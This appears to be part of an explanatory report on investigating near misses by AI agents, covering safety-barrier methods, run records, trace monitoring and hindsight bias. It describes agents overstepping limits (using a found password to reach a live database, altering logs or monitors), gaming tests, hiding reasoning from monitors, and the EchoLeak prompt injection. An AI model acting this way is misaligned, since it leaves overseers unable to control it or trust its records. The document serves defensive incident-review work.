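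A bow-tie diagram puts the barriers in order. *Bow Tie Methodology*, from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), describes it as a fault tree and an event tree on either side of a point where control is lost. The left side shows the threats that could lead to that point and the controls meant to prevent it. The right side shows the possible consequences and the controls that could still stop or limit them. The reviewer traces the event's path, marks each control along it, and can then see which other paths rely on the same control.

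The team's conclusions depend on where it puts the knot. In the invented case, if the company puts it at "live data deleted", everything that happened lies on the left, and the near miss looks like successful prevention. If the knot is "agent has access to the live database", prevention had already failed, and the right-hand side contains almost nothing except a colleague who happened to walk past. The earlier knot is usually more useful for agents because it shows how little protection was left once the agent had exceeded its limits.

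### Which layers count

None of these three methods estimates how much protection a set of barriers provides. Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to do that. According to *LOPA*, a book by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, analysts consider one pair of cause and consequence at a time. They multiply the expected frequency of the cause by the probability that each layer fails, then check whether the result meets the company's limit for tolerable risk.

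A safeguard must pass three tests to count as a layer. It must be effective, meaning it prevents the consequence when it works as designed. It must be independent of whatever set off the event and of the parts other layers use. And it must be auditable, so somebody can check the claimed failure rate. Primatech, a consultancy, adds that the same safeguard may count in one scenario but not in another, and that analysts often get this wrong.

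Suppose a company's agents mistakenly try to delete live data 10 times a year. Three controls can stop them: the account's permissions, a second person's approval, and a monitor that can end the run. Each fails one time in 10. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). At 10 attempts a year, the company would lose live data about once a century.

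Now suppose that all three controls use the same label to tell whether a database is live or a test copy, and that the label is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. When a live database has a test label, the permissions allow the deletion, the approval step doesn't trigger, and the monitor classifies the command as routine. All three controls therefore fail together in at least 5 per cent of attempts. In the other 95 per cent, they still all fail together once in 1,000 attempts, which brings the total to about 5.1 per cent. That is about 50 times the first estimate, and the company can expect to lose live data about once every two years.

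This is common-cause failure, and adding another control of the same kind barely helps. A fourth control that reads the same label and fails one time in 10 would lower the figure only from 5.1 to 5.0 per cent. A fourth control that ignores the label and instead checks whether customers are connected to the database would lower it to about 0.5 per cent. Ordinary testing may also miss the problem. If staff test each control only on correctly labelled databases, each will fail at the expected rate of one in 10, and the tests won't reveal the shared fault. They also need to test the controls with a wrong label.

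In industry, the shared fault is often a management decision. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson cites the Bhopal pesticide plant in India, where economic pressure, poor maintenance and flawed design had undermined many layers of defence before the 1984 gas leak. JPT's *Advanced Process Safety Barrier Management*, from the oil industry, also names organizational deficiencies as a common cause of barrier failures, and recommends investigating each failed barrier before there is an accident. For agents, that means reviewing any monitor that went silent, even if no agent misbehaved during that time.

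Agents make it especially hard to keep a control independent of the event's cause. Unlike a broken pump, an agent might also alter the control that should catch the failure, if it has permission to edit the monitor's configuration or the database labels. A control that the agent can alter shouldn't count as an independent layer in any scenario where the agent is the cause.

### Instructions, training and people who happen to be watching

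The tests for a layer help with disputed safeguards, such as the prompt instruction "Do not touch live data". This instruction is a control in the broad sense because it is meant to prevent an unwanted event, and it may work most of the time. But it isn't independent of the cause, because the event begins when the model departs from its instructions, and the control works only if the same model follows them.

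A LOPA analyst can still give the instruction credit by lowering the estimate of how often the event begins. If a clearer one-sentence instruction cuts mistaken attempts from 10 a year to two, expected losses also fall by four-fifths. But it gives no protection in the two runs where the agent goes ahead anyway.

The same reasoning applies to the model's training. A developer can train a model to stop and ask when a password doesn't work, and can measure how often it does so, so training is a reasonable corrective action. But it is still a control on how often attempts occur, and a customer usually can't audit it.

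People are harder to classify. Nobody had asked the colleague in the invented case to watch, but being asked wouldn't have been enough to make them a control. Leveson describes a chemical plant whose managers seemed to rely on the operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, without giving them the information or training to do it. To be a control, a user needs to know what to look for, be able to see it, and have enough time and a way to stop the agent. A user who approves 200 requests a day may have too little time to be one.

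Policies and training courses belong in a separate category. IOGP's *Standardization of barrier definitions* (2016), from the international association of oil and gas producers, lists management system elements separately from hardware and human barriers. For example, a rule that engineers must replace passwords every month keeps the real control, the expiry of old passwords, in working order, but the rule itself doesn't block a login. A reviewer who lists both would count the same protection twice.

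### Five kinds of failure

A finding that a control failed is more useful if it also says how, because the repair depends on the kind of failure. There are five kinds: the control was absent; somebody had switched it off; it was not designed for this event; it gave a signal that nobody acted on; or it acted but did not stop the event.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, which Leveson analyses at length, involved four of them. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, the pellets that speed up the reaction. The control system had no emergency stop for a sharp rise in temperature and pressure. The designers had set up the automation for normal running, and it gave little help during a restart. Alarms sounded, but the operators expected them and thought they were normal. The pressure relief devices opened but could not release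 the gas fast enough.

A control can also fail because it is out of service. The Bhopal plant had turned off its refrigeration, which was one of its protections. The inoperative alarms and level sensors at BP's Texas City refinery probably belong in this category too, since postponed maintenance had the same effect as turning them off.

Tripod Beta, an investigation method from the oil industry, sorts barriers more coarsely. Shell funded the original Tripod research in the 1980s, and Reason took part. *The Tripod Beta user guide*, from the Energy Institute, has investigators establish what happened, identify which barriers should have been in place, classify each as failed, effective or missing, and then ask why. Some versions of the method add "inadequate" for a barrier that worked as intended but wasn't enough.

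| Kind of failure | Example with an agent | Tripod Beta category | Where to begin the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody had limited which machines the agent could reach | Missing | Add the control |
| Switched off | An engineer disabled an alarm during maintenance and forgot it | Failed | Find out why it stayed off, and make that visible |
| Not designed for this event | The monitor reads typed commands, but the agent used a browser | Inadequate or missing | Extend the control or add another |
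| Gave a signal nobody acted on | An alert went to an inbox that nobody reads at night | Failed | Change who receives it, and reduce false alarms |
| Acted but did not hold | The server blocked one account, and the agent used another | Inadequate or failed | Strengthen the control or put another behind it |

The finer division is useful mainly because "failed" covers both an alarm that was off and an alarm that rang when nobody was there to hear it. Buying a better alarm would waste money in the second case. Tripod Beta, however, includes effective barriers, which a review of a near miss also needs to record because the company may otherwise remove the one control that worked.

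Wolters Kluwer's *Tripod Beta* also distinguishes between barriers that prevent people or things from being exposed to a hazard and barriers that protect them if they are exposed. If the hazard is an agent with a working password, revoking the password reduces the database's exposure, while a 24-hour delay on all deletions protects the database. The delay would also help against a careless engineer or an intruder.

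The five kinds sometimes overlap. If a user clicks "approve" without reading, the approval step gave a signal that nobody really acted on, but it could also be classed as a control that acted and did not hold. The report therefore needs to include the detail behind the label. "Absent" is the label most exposed to hindsight, because whether a control was missing depends on what someone could reasonably have expected beforehand.

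### STAMP and CAST

Leveson argues that reviewers can miss the cause of an accident if they look only for failed barriers. During a restart at Moerdijk, operators warmed the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the route to the flare, the tower that burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. The system worked as its designers intended, but it also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

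According to Leveson, none of the physical controls failed before the vessels burst. A reviewer checking a list of barriers could have marked the protection system as effective, even though it helped cause the explosion. The calculation for independent layers would not have revealed this either, because it includes the chance that a layer fails but not the chance that a working layer makes things worse.

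Her alternative is STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats safety as keeping a system within limits, such as a maximum pressure. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts to keep the system within those limits. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the system's current state, and updates that picture with feedback from the system. Control can fail if the picture is false, if the feedback is late or missing, or if two controllers work against each other. Managers and regulators are also controllers, so "control" covers much more here than "barrier" does.

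At Moerdijk, the designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody repeated them as the catalyst's composition changed over the years. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell sites without an explosion. A rule requiring new tests whenever the catalyst changed might have corrected the belief, but no extra barrier would have.

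CAST, or Causal Analysis based on STAMP, is the review method that follows from this. *Using Systems Theoretic Process Analysis and Causal Analysis* (Dainoff, Murray and colleagues, 2022) applied a simplified version to an unplanned shutdown at a two-reactor nuclear plant. The plant had replaced one reactor's analogue turbine controls with a digital system. During the restart, an operator followed the written procedure, but the button he needed next was greyed out on the screen. He pressed another button, which the upgrade had changed for emergency use. It closed all the steam bypass valves at once, and the reactor shut down automatically.

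The night crew had a similar problem the evening before. They recovered, switched procedures and finished the job, but they did not log the problem or tell the other crews. CAST reviewers ask the same questions about each person or group: what they were responsible for, what they contributed, what was wrong with their understanding or process, and what circumstances influenced them. The night crew did not think the event was serious enough to report, and Dainoff and colleagues suspect that the culture discouraged reporting near misses.

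They then examine the upgrade. Nobody had revised the procedure or tried it on the simulator with the new controls. Many people were changing the documents, and no single person was accountable for this procedure. The upgrade team had relied too heavily on operators' experience to catch technical flaws, so it had counted on a barrier that didn't exist. A barrier analysis would probably have found the missing simulator test. It would have been less likely to find that the upgrade team was relying on the operators as a safeguard while the operators were relying on the procedure, which the team hadn't revised.

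In the invented database case, the agent and the engineer were wrong about the password, and the manager may have assumed the agent would ask before deleting anything important. A reviewer using CAST would look for feedback that could have corrected each belief in time. For example, the server could have displayed "live customer data" at login, which would have informed the agent and anyone watching.

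### Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, objects to the focus on failure. In the usual approach, which he calls Safety-I, people study what went wrong and try to make it happen less often. In Safety-II, they study ordinary work, which usually goes well because people adjust to conditions the procedures don't cover. At the nuclear plant, a Safety-II reviewer would start by asking the night crew what they noticed, how they recovered and how often crews have to improvise like this.

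The equivalent for agents is to look at the runs that nobody reported. An agent may have encountered an expired password 40 times that month. If it stopped and asked in 38 of those runs, the reviewer can compare them with the other two and may find that the wording of the task made the difference. If it searched for another password all 40 times, the near miss was its normal behaviour, which this time reached the wrong database. Agents often leave detailed logs, so this comparison may be easier than it would be with people.

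Admiring successful adjustments is risky because they can hide the fault that made them necessary. The night crew's skilful recovery left the day crew with the same faulty procedure. Leveson also rejects the contrast, writing in *Safety III* (2020) that what Hollnagel describes as Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what engineers actually do.

### The defence of the Swiss cheese model

Hollnagel and Leveson both consider Reason's model too simple for modern systems. Hollnagel classes it as a linear model, in which causes add up in sequence without interacting. Leveson calls it a version of the older view of accidents as falling dominoes, and objects that it assumes barriers are independent.

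Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics consider only the simplified drawing of 2000. Reason published several other versions, including one in 1995 with feedback between the levels of an organization, and he included senior managers' decisions from the start. They also say Leveson clearly misread the model when she wrote that it treats an operator's unsafe act as the final event, because the final event is the accident. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, also argues that the critics got the model wrong. Larouzee and Le Coze add that commercial motives may play a part, since safety models help to sell consulting work. The same applies to Reason, who ran a consulting firm with Wreathall.

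The defenders have a good case about what Reason wrote. His model is hardly static, since the holes keep moving, and a latent condition such as a cut in the maintenance budget can open holes in several slices at once. Much of what investigators found with CAST at the nuclear plant would also count as latent conditions. But most people know only the drawing, which doesn't show that two slices might share a fault or that one might work against another. Anyone who uses the drawing for agents has to check for both separately.

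It is harder to say which approach produces better reviews. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute his model, and said that he valued practical usefulness more. Leveson reports a comparison of two expert teams analysing a fertilizer plant. One used HAZOP, the chemical industry's standard method for finding hazards in a design, and the other used STPA, the version of her method for analysing a system in advance. Neither team knew that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw in the automation that had contributed to the fire. The STPA team found the flaw with less than half the people and time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single plant and tests how well the methods predict accidents rather than how well they support reviews afterwards.

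The kind of failure is a reasonable guide to how much analysis a near miss needs. If an alarm had been off for a week, a list of the barriers quickly shows reviewers what to repair, and they may only need to ask why nobody noticed. If every control worked as designed and the agent still reached the live database, the list shows nothing to repair, so reviewers need to examine how the controls affected each other and what the people and the agent believed at the time.

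## What the records of an agent's run can show

The label a reviewer gives a failed control depends on what was recorded at the time. For example, if nobody responded to an unfamiliar login, only the alarm's history can show whether the alarm was off or its message went unread.

| Record | Question that a reviewer cannot answer without it |
|---|---|
| Tool calls and their results | Did the command pass through the control or go around it? |
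| Refused actions | Did the control ever act, and what did the agent try next? |
| Reasoning trace | Had the agent taken account of the limit before crossing it? |
| System prompt and user's task | Did an instruction forbid the action, and did another one conflict with it? |
| Model version and settings | Had staff tested the control with the model that was running? |
| Permissions in force | Could the account have done the damage at that moment? |
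| Alerts, with times sent and opened | Did the monitor miss the event, or did people miss the alert? |
| Logs from the systems the agent touched | Did the action take effect, and is anything missing from the agent's own log? |

A review can miss refused actions, because a system may log only the commands it ran. If the server rejected 30 passwords before the agent found one that worked, a lock after five failed attempts is a candidate for the control that should have caught the event. Without a record of the rejections, the agent would appear to have found the password on its first try. In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to preserve rejected actions along with tool calls and network logs, according to National Law Review.

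An agent's permissions at the time of a near miss are hard to reconstruct because an engineer who hears of the event will usually, and rightly, revoke the password within minutes. The settings page then shows the account as changed, so reviewers need an earlier copy or a history of changes. They also need the exact model version, because a vendor can replace the model behind a product without renaming the product, and a monitor that worked well on the old model may do worse on the new one.

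### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues connect records to causes more systematically, by listing the information an investigator would need to test for each of their three kinds of cause.

To examine system factors, investigators need technical documentation, logs from each part of the scaffolding, and a list of what changed in each version. The list matters because changes that seem harmless separately can cause a fault together. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own.

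The evidence for contextual factors includes the user's prompt, the pages the agent read, and the state of each tool before, during and after the run. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record how the agent gained access to a tool, for instance with a password from the user or through an account it created. In the invented case, that entry would show that nobody had given the agent the password.

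For cognitive errors, investigators need to find the step at which the agent went wrong. If the agent never read the line that marked the database as live, it made an error of observation. If it read the line but assumed that a working password meant it had permission, it made an error of understanding. An agent that put finishing the task ahead of the rule made a bad decision, and one that meant to delete the test database but typed the wrong name made an error of action. A clearer label might prevent the error of observation but would do little about the bad decision. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for visible flaws in what an agent writes and does, without claiming that it has a human-like mind. The reasoning trace is one of the few records they consider relevant to all three kinds of cause.

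Their worked example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The system factor was scaffolding that did not catch the malicious text coming in or the private data going out. The contextual factor was an inbox that Copilot could read and an attacker could send email to. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or that it recognised the text as hostile and complied anyway.

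Public advisories don't show which case occurred, and the choice of control depends on the answer. Marking outside text as untrusted might help in the first case, but probably not in the second. An outsider also can't tell whether Microsoft had no suitable filter or had one that missed this email. Ezell and colleagues conclude that investigators would need the activity logs, the reasoning traces, and the documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the repair.

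The framework is a good guide to which records to collect. It is less useful for deciding how far to trust each one, which matters most for text the agent wrote.

### An agent's explanation after the event

When a user asks an agent why it deleted a database, the model generates a new, plausible answer from the text in its context, which may include its earlier commands and their results. It has no separate memory of its reasons. If the scaffolding has removed the earlier reasoning to save space, the model generates its answer without it. The wording of the question also affects the answer, since "Why did you ignore the rule?" implies that the agent had considered the rule. The "confession" that the PocketOS agent wrote after its deletion is an answer of this kind.

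In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Mythos 5's direct answers about harm often didn't match its actions, which is another reason for caution about agents' accounts of themselves. The security executive writing in TechRadar recommends treating such accounts as claims rather than as evidence. A claim can still be useful. If the agent writes that it found the password in a certain file, the reviewer can check whether the log shows it opening that file. The reviewer can also give the same log to a model that took no part in the run and ask it for an explanation. If that explanation is just as convincing, the agent's own probably added nothing to what the log already showed.

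### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is better evidence than a later explanation because the model wrote it before acting. The OpenAI agent that planned to skip its unit tests, for example, wrote the plan in its trace. Ezell and colleagues cite the same research to show that penalising such reasoning in training can lead models to hide the behaviour. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before relying on a trace that shows no sign of misbehaviour.

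In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much a reasoning trace can leave out. They put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in the trace in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

Suppose the 25 per cent figure also held for the agent in the invented case, and the reviewer initially thinks it equally likely that the agent considered the rule about live data or overlooked it. If the trace mentions the rule, the reviewer knows that the agent considered it. If it doesn't, the chance that the agent considered the rule falls only from 50 to 43 per cent. A plan to get around a limit is therefore strong evidence when it appears in a trace, but its absence shows very little.

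Misbehaviour may be harder to detect in the traces of more recent models. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the trace. Gizmodo quotes a finding that Astra sometimes shortened its trace disproportionately when testers simply told it that a monitor was present.

Forkast reports that controllability, which is how well a model can shape its trace on request, rose from 16.1 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra for traces of the same length. For a reviewer, this means that the model can more easily write a trace to suit its reader. When testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the trace caught fewer than 11 per cent of the cases it should have caught, down from nearly 100 per cent.

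OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The company has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. These qualifications are fair, and the 11 per cent figure does not describe an ordinary run. The figure is more relevant if a reviewer suspects prompt injection, because an attacker could also use hidden text to tell the agent to keep its plans out of the trace.

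Part of an agent's reasoning may never appear in words. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that repeats some of the model's internal calculations, and that this leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised earlier coverage of the design for causing undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the design. According to The Stack, another OpenAI researcher, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he was deeply worried that models were becoming harder to monitor and that trace monitoring "has no good substitute now".

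### Logs that the agent can change

Tool calls and server logs don't depend on a model's honesty, but they are weak evidence if the agent could have edited them. AISI's agent rewrote some of its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, and reviewers of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident also had to deal with altered records. Under the October practices, operators should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs where agents cannot interfere with them.

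A common way to detect changes to a log is to give each entry a checksum, a short code calculated from that entry and the checksum before it. If somebody changes entry 400, its checksum no longer matches. An agent that can rewrite the whole file could recalculate every checksum, so the operator must also keep a copy of the latest one on a machine that the agent can't reach. Even then, the method reveals only later changes, so an entry that was false when it was written will pass the check.

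The TechRadar article favors logs from the system that received the agent's action, because that system writes them itself. A customer who rents an agent may have no other complete record, since the vendor keeps the record of the run. But these logs identify an account, which doesn't always show who used it. In the invented case, the database would log the agent's visit under the password owner's name, and the reviewer would have to compare the log's times with those of the agent's tool calls. If the two clocks differed by several minutes, the reviewer could blame an innocent engineer. Giving each agent its own short-lived password, as the article recommends, largely avoids this.

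Logs may also be deleted before an incident comes to light. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation, while some approved customers had agreements that it would store nothing. TechRadar reports that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days.

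Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) gives the US federal baseline as six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. CISA warns that a log can be useless in an investigation if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or is kept only as a summary.

### Why a rerun may go differently

Running the task again may not fill gaps in the records, because a model usually chooses each word partly at random from several likely ones, and a different word early on can send the agent to a different file. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of repeating its original choice at each of 200 steps, its chance of repeating the whole run is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent.

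The surroundings also change when a web page gets a new paragraph, a password expires, or the vendor updates the model. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the model version, the settings and the random seed (the number that starts the random choices), and to give investigators secure access to the model when the event is severe enough to justify it. Even an exact copy of the software may not be enough. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. A model might therefore behave better in a reconstruction than it did in the event.

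Reviewers can learn more by rerunning the agent from just before the step that matters. If they have saved everything the agent had read and the state of its files, they can do this 100 times and count how often it uses the password. If it does so 30 times, the company needs a control against this behaviour, although the count doesn't explain why the agent used the password the first time. A replay test runs a control on the recorded event, so it doesn't depend on the agent repeating the action.

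### When AI models read the logs

A person who spends 10 seconds on each step would need about 14 hours to read a run of 5,000 steps. A model can read it in far less time and then search thousands of other runs for the same pattern. The October practices call for operators to check whether similar agents were involved or had the same control failure, and few companies have enough staff to do that by hand.

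The results still need a lot of checking. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs contain the behaviour, and the model finds nine of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will return about 109 runs, of which about 100 are false alarms, and nothing in its output will show that it missed a real case. Measuring the misses requires runs where the right answer is already known, and participants in NIST's workshops said good reference data of this kind is scarce.

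The October practices recommend that people verify key facts and that models from another family cross-check them, because a model from the agent's own family may share its blind spots. Some of the text in the log, which the agent wrote or read, may also be able to manipulate the model reading it. The practices tell operators to allow for this when they design monitors.

Help Net Security reports that CISA treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. In practice, the model should cite the log entry behind each finding, a person should open that entry, and the company should keep the original log after the summary is written.

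### Evidence that reviewers cannot get

Some of the missing evidence exists but is scattered. Rao and colleagues describe logs spread across many machines, with delays that prevent anyone from capturing the state of all the agents at one instant. Developers, hosting companies and providers each have only part of the information. In an exercise where teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A customer reviewing a near miss usually lacks it too, and so has little chance of confirming a system factor without help.

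Privacy is another obstacle. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and even time stamps can help identify a user. MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop recognised a conflict between keeping prompts and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans to examine whether its log management guidance needs to change, but has set no deadline.

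The workshop also made it a technical priority to record activity at the level of the agent's reasoning, because ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. The advice is sensible, but it came four months before OpenAI reported how much less readable Astra's traces were. A company that follows it should also be able to reconstruct the run from tool calls, permissions and outside logs.

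Customers often have to arrange access to this evidence before anything goes wrong. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted vendor contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. That could add some pressure, because a customer whose vendor won't release the record of the run would struggle to produce such a report.

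## What it means to say a control should have caught the event

With the records in hand, reviewers can test the claim that a particular control should have caught the event. Security teams make such claims routinely. At the software company GitLab, engineers go through the timeline of a finished incident, match the attacker's actions to chances of detecting them, and list the alerts that should have fired. The claim sounds simple, but it combines four premises:

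1. The event left a signal that the control could see.
2. A rule fixed beforehand would have flagged that signal at a tolerable rate of false alarms.
3. The flag would have reached a person or program able to stop the agent in time.
4. The stop would have held.

The control would have caught the event if and only if all four premises are true, however obvious the trouble looks afterwards. Saying it "should have" caught the event also means that the company had good reason, at the time, to have that control in working order.

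### Four questions at each step

The signal has to be visible to the control. An investigator with every log and a week to read them can see far more than a monitor that reads one log in real time. In the invented case of the test databases, an alarm for unknown accounts would have missed the agent, which used a known one. TechInformed reports that official guidance on agents gives a similar warning. If someone with few permissions tricks a trusted agent into acting for them, the action appears in the audit log under the agent's identity and may look legitimate.

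Operators can also create signals. NIST, NSA and CISA suggest canaries in their October practices, according to National Law Review. A canary can be a decoy password that no task requires, so any attempt to use it suggests that an agent has exceeded its limits.

A rule that should have caught the event must be one that somebody could have written beforehand, because a reviewer who knows what happened can always write a rule that fits it. "Flag any use of the password in this file" fails this test, because an engineer who knew about the password would have removed it. Somebody could have written "Flag any login to the live database from a machine that runs agents" knowing only that agents should not be logging in there. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* describes a trade-off between narrow rules, which miss new kinds of failure, and broad ones, which wear staff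 out with alerts about legitimate work.

Reviewers judge the response by comparing the time the agent needed to get from the flagged step to the harm with the time the company usually takes to react. An engineer who opens alerts after six minutes can't stop an agent that needs 90 seconds, though a program might be able to. Someone also has to be watching for alerts, and SC Media warns that a separate monitoring system for agents produces "a second console nobody watches". A broken monitor raises no alert, so the October practices call for shutdown policies that also cover monitor outages and tampering, The Vanguard USA reports.

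Stopping an agent works only if it has no other way to continue. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop discussed how isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach several tools and connected services. Ending the agent's session on the live database would also achieve little if the agent could log in again with the same password.

For the invented case, the answers might look like this:

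| Step | Signal | False alarms from a rule | Response in time | Would the stop hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test server refuses the expired password | A failed login | Many, since passwords expire all the time | The scaffolding could pause the run | Yes, if only a person can restart it |
| The agent searches the files for a password | The search command | Some, since a few tasks need such a search | Only an automatic pause is fast enough | Doubtful, if the agent has already read the password |
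| The agent logs in to the live database | A login from a machine that runs agents | Very few, since no agent should be there | The database could refuse the connection | Yes, unless there is another way in |
| The agent writes the command to delete | The command | Few, since staff rarely delete live data | An approval step could hold the command | Yes, unless another tool can also delete |

Based on these answers, the login is the most promising point at which to catch the event. Hardly any legitimate work looks like it, and the database can refuse the connection without waiting for anyone. The agent's password was refused earlier, but stopping every agent with an expired password would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

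### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

False alarms are easy to overlook in a review, because the record of a single event doesn't contain any.

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a year, and in ten of them an agent breaches its limits. The company's monitor flags 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other runs. It will flag nine of the ten breaches but also about 1,000 ordinary runs, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be real. A model that searches old logs will also produce mostly false alerts.

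A reviewer who examines one of those nine breaches can truthfully write that the monitor would have flagged it. That is a much weaker claim than "would have caught", because staff might not have acted on the alert. At 15 minutes each, the alerts would take about 250 hours to check, which is more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. If the staff reach a quarter of the alerts in time, can't tell beforehand which ones matter, and stop the agent nine times in ten when they try, the chance of catching a given breach is 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9, or about 20 per cent.

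Real breaches may be somewhat more common than in this example. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security firm BeyondTrust, mentions a lab that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about 43 per million. At that rate, about one alert in 27 would be real. The true incident rate could be higher, since a lab can count only the incidents it has found. The same article cites BeyondTrust research in which coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks. A rule that checked each command and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them would raise about 46 false alarms a day.

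How good a monitor looks depends on how common breaches are. In test runs like AISI's in July, where agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122, this monitor would flag about nine real breaches and usually raise no false alarms. A team that tried it only on such runs would think it almost perfect and then be disappointed in daily work, where breaches may be thousands of times rarer.

The company could try to make the monitor more precise, but for half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one ordinary run in 110,000. Adding a second check that looks only at flagged runs is usually more practical. If that check keeps nine in ten of the real breaches and one in 20 of the false alarms, about eight breaches remain among 58 alerts, few enough for a person to read. This works only if the second check and the monitor make different mistakes.

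How many false alarms are tolerable also depends on what a flag does. If each flag wakes an engineer, 1,000 false alarms a year means almost three a night. If a flag only makes the agent wait for the user's confirmation, one run in 1,000 pauses unnecessarily, and most users would barely notice. A finding that a monitor "would have flagged" an event should therefore include the false-alarm rate and what the flag would have triggered.

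### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

People who know how an event ended tend to think they would have predicted it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this tendency. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words, for instance on the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, and for three of these groups the stated outcome was false.

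Students who had read only the passage gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57 per cent. Across four events, the reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. Similarly, a log line about a refused password may stand out only because the reviewer knows what the agent did next.

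In the other two experiments, Fischhoff tested whether people could ignore the outcome. He asked 80 students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and 94 students to estimate how people who didn't know had answered. The reported outcome still raised their estimates by 9.2 and 8.7 points, respectively. A reviewer who tries to ignore the outcome will probably still be influenced by it.

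Fischhoff was influenced by Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, he recalls how hindsight led people to blame the navy's commander for missing signals buried in noise. The commander's critics could show that the signals existed, but they also needed to show that someone could have picked them out before the attack.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's results on hindsight bias have had mixed success. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The wider literature is more favourable. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 articles on the bias and describes it as robust across ages, cultures and fields. The effect is probably real, but its size in any one review is hard to predict.

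Outcome bias is the related error of judging a decision worse because it turned out badly, even when the probabilities are known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when told he survived and −0.05 when told he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

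Professionals are also prone to outcome bias. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports how 191 Dutch doctors judged the care in several cases. For a patient with abdominal pain, 84 per cent of the doctors who didn't learn the outcome rated the care as adequate, compared with 88 per cent of those told of a good outcome and 44 per cent of those told of a bad one. Years of experience made no difference. In a case of excellent care, the outcome had no significant effect. The bias may therefore matter most when the work is open to some criticism, as a company's controls usually are after a near miss.

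Because a near miss ends well, outcome bias tends to make reviewers judge the controls too favorably, just as Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged the spacecraft manager who got lucky generously. Hindsight bias can still make reviewers judge the staff too harshly, since they know that something nearly went wrong.

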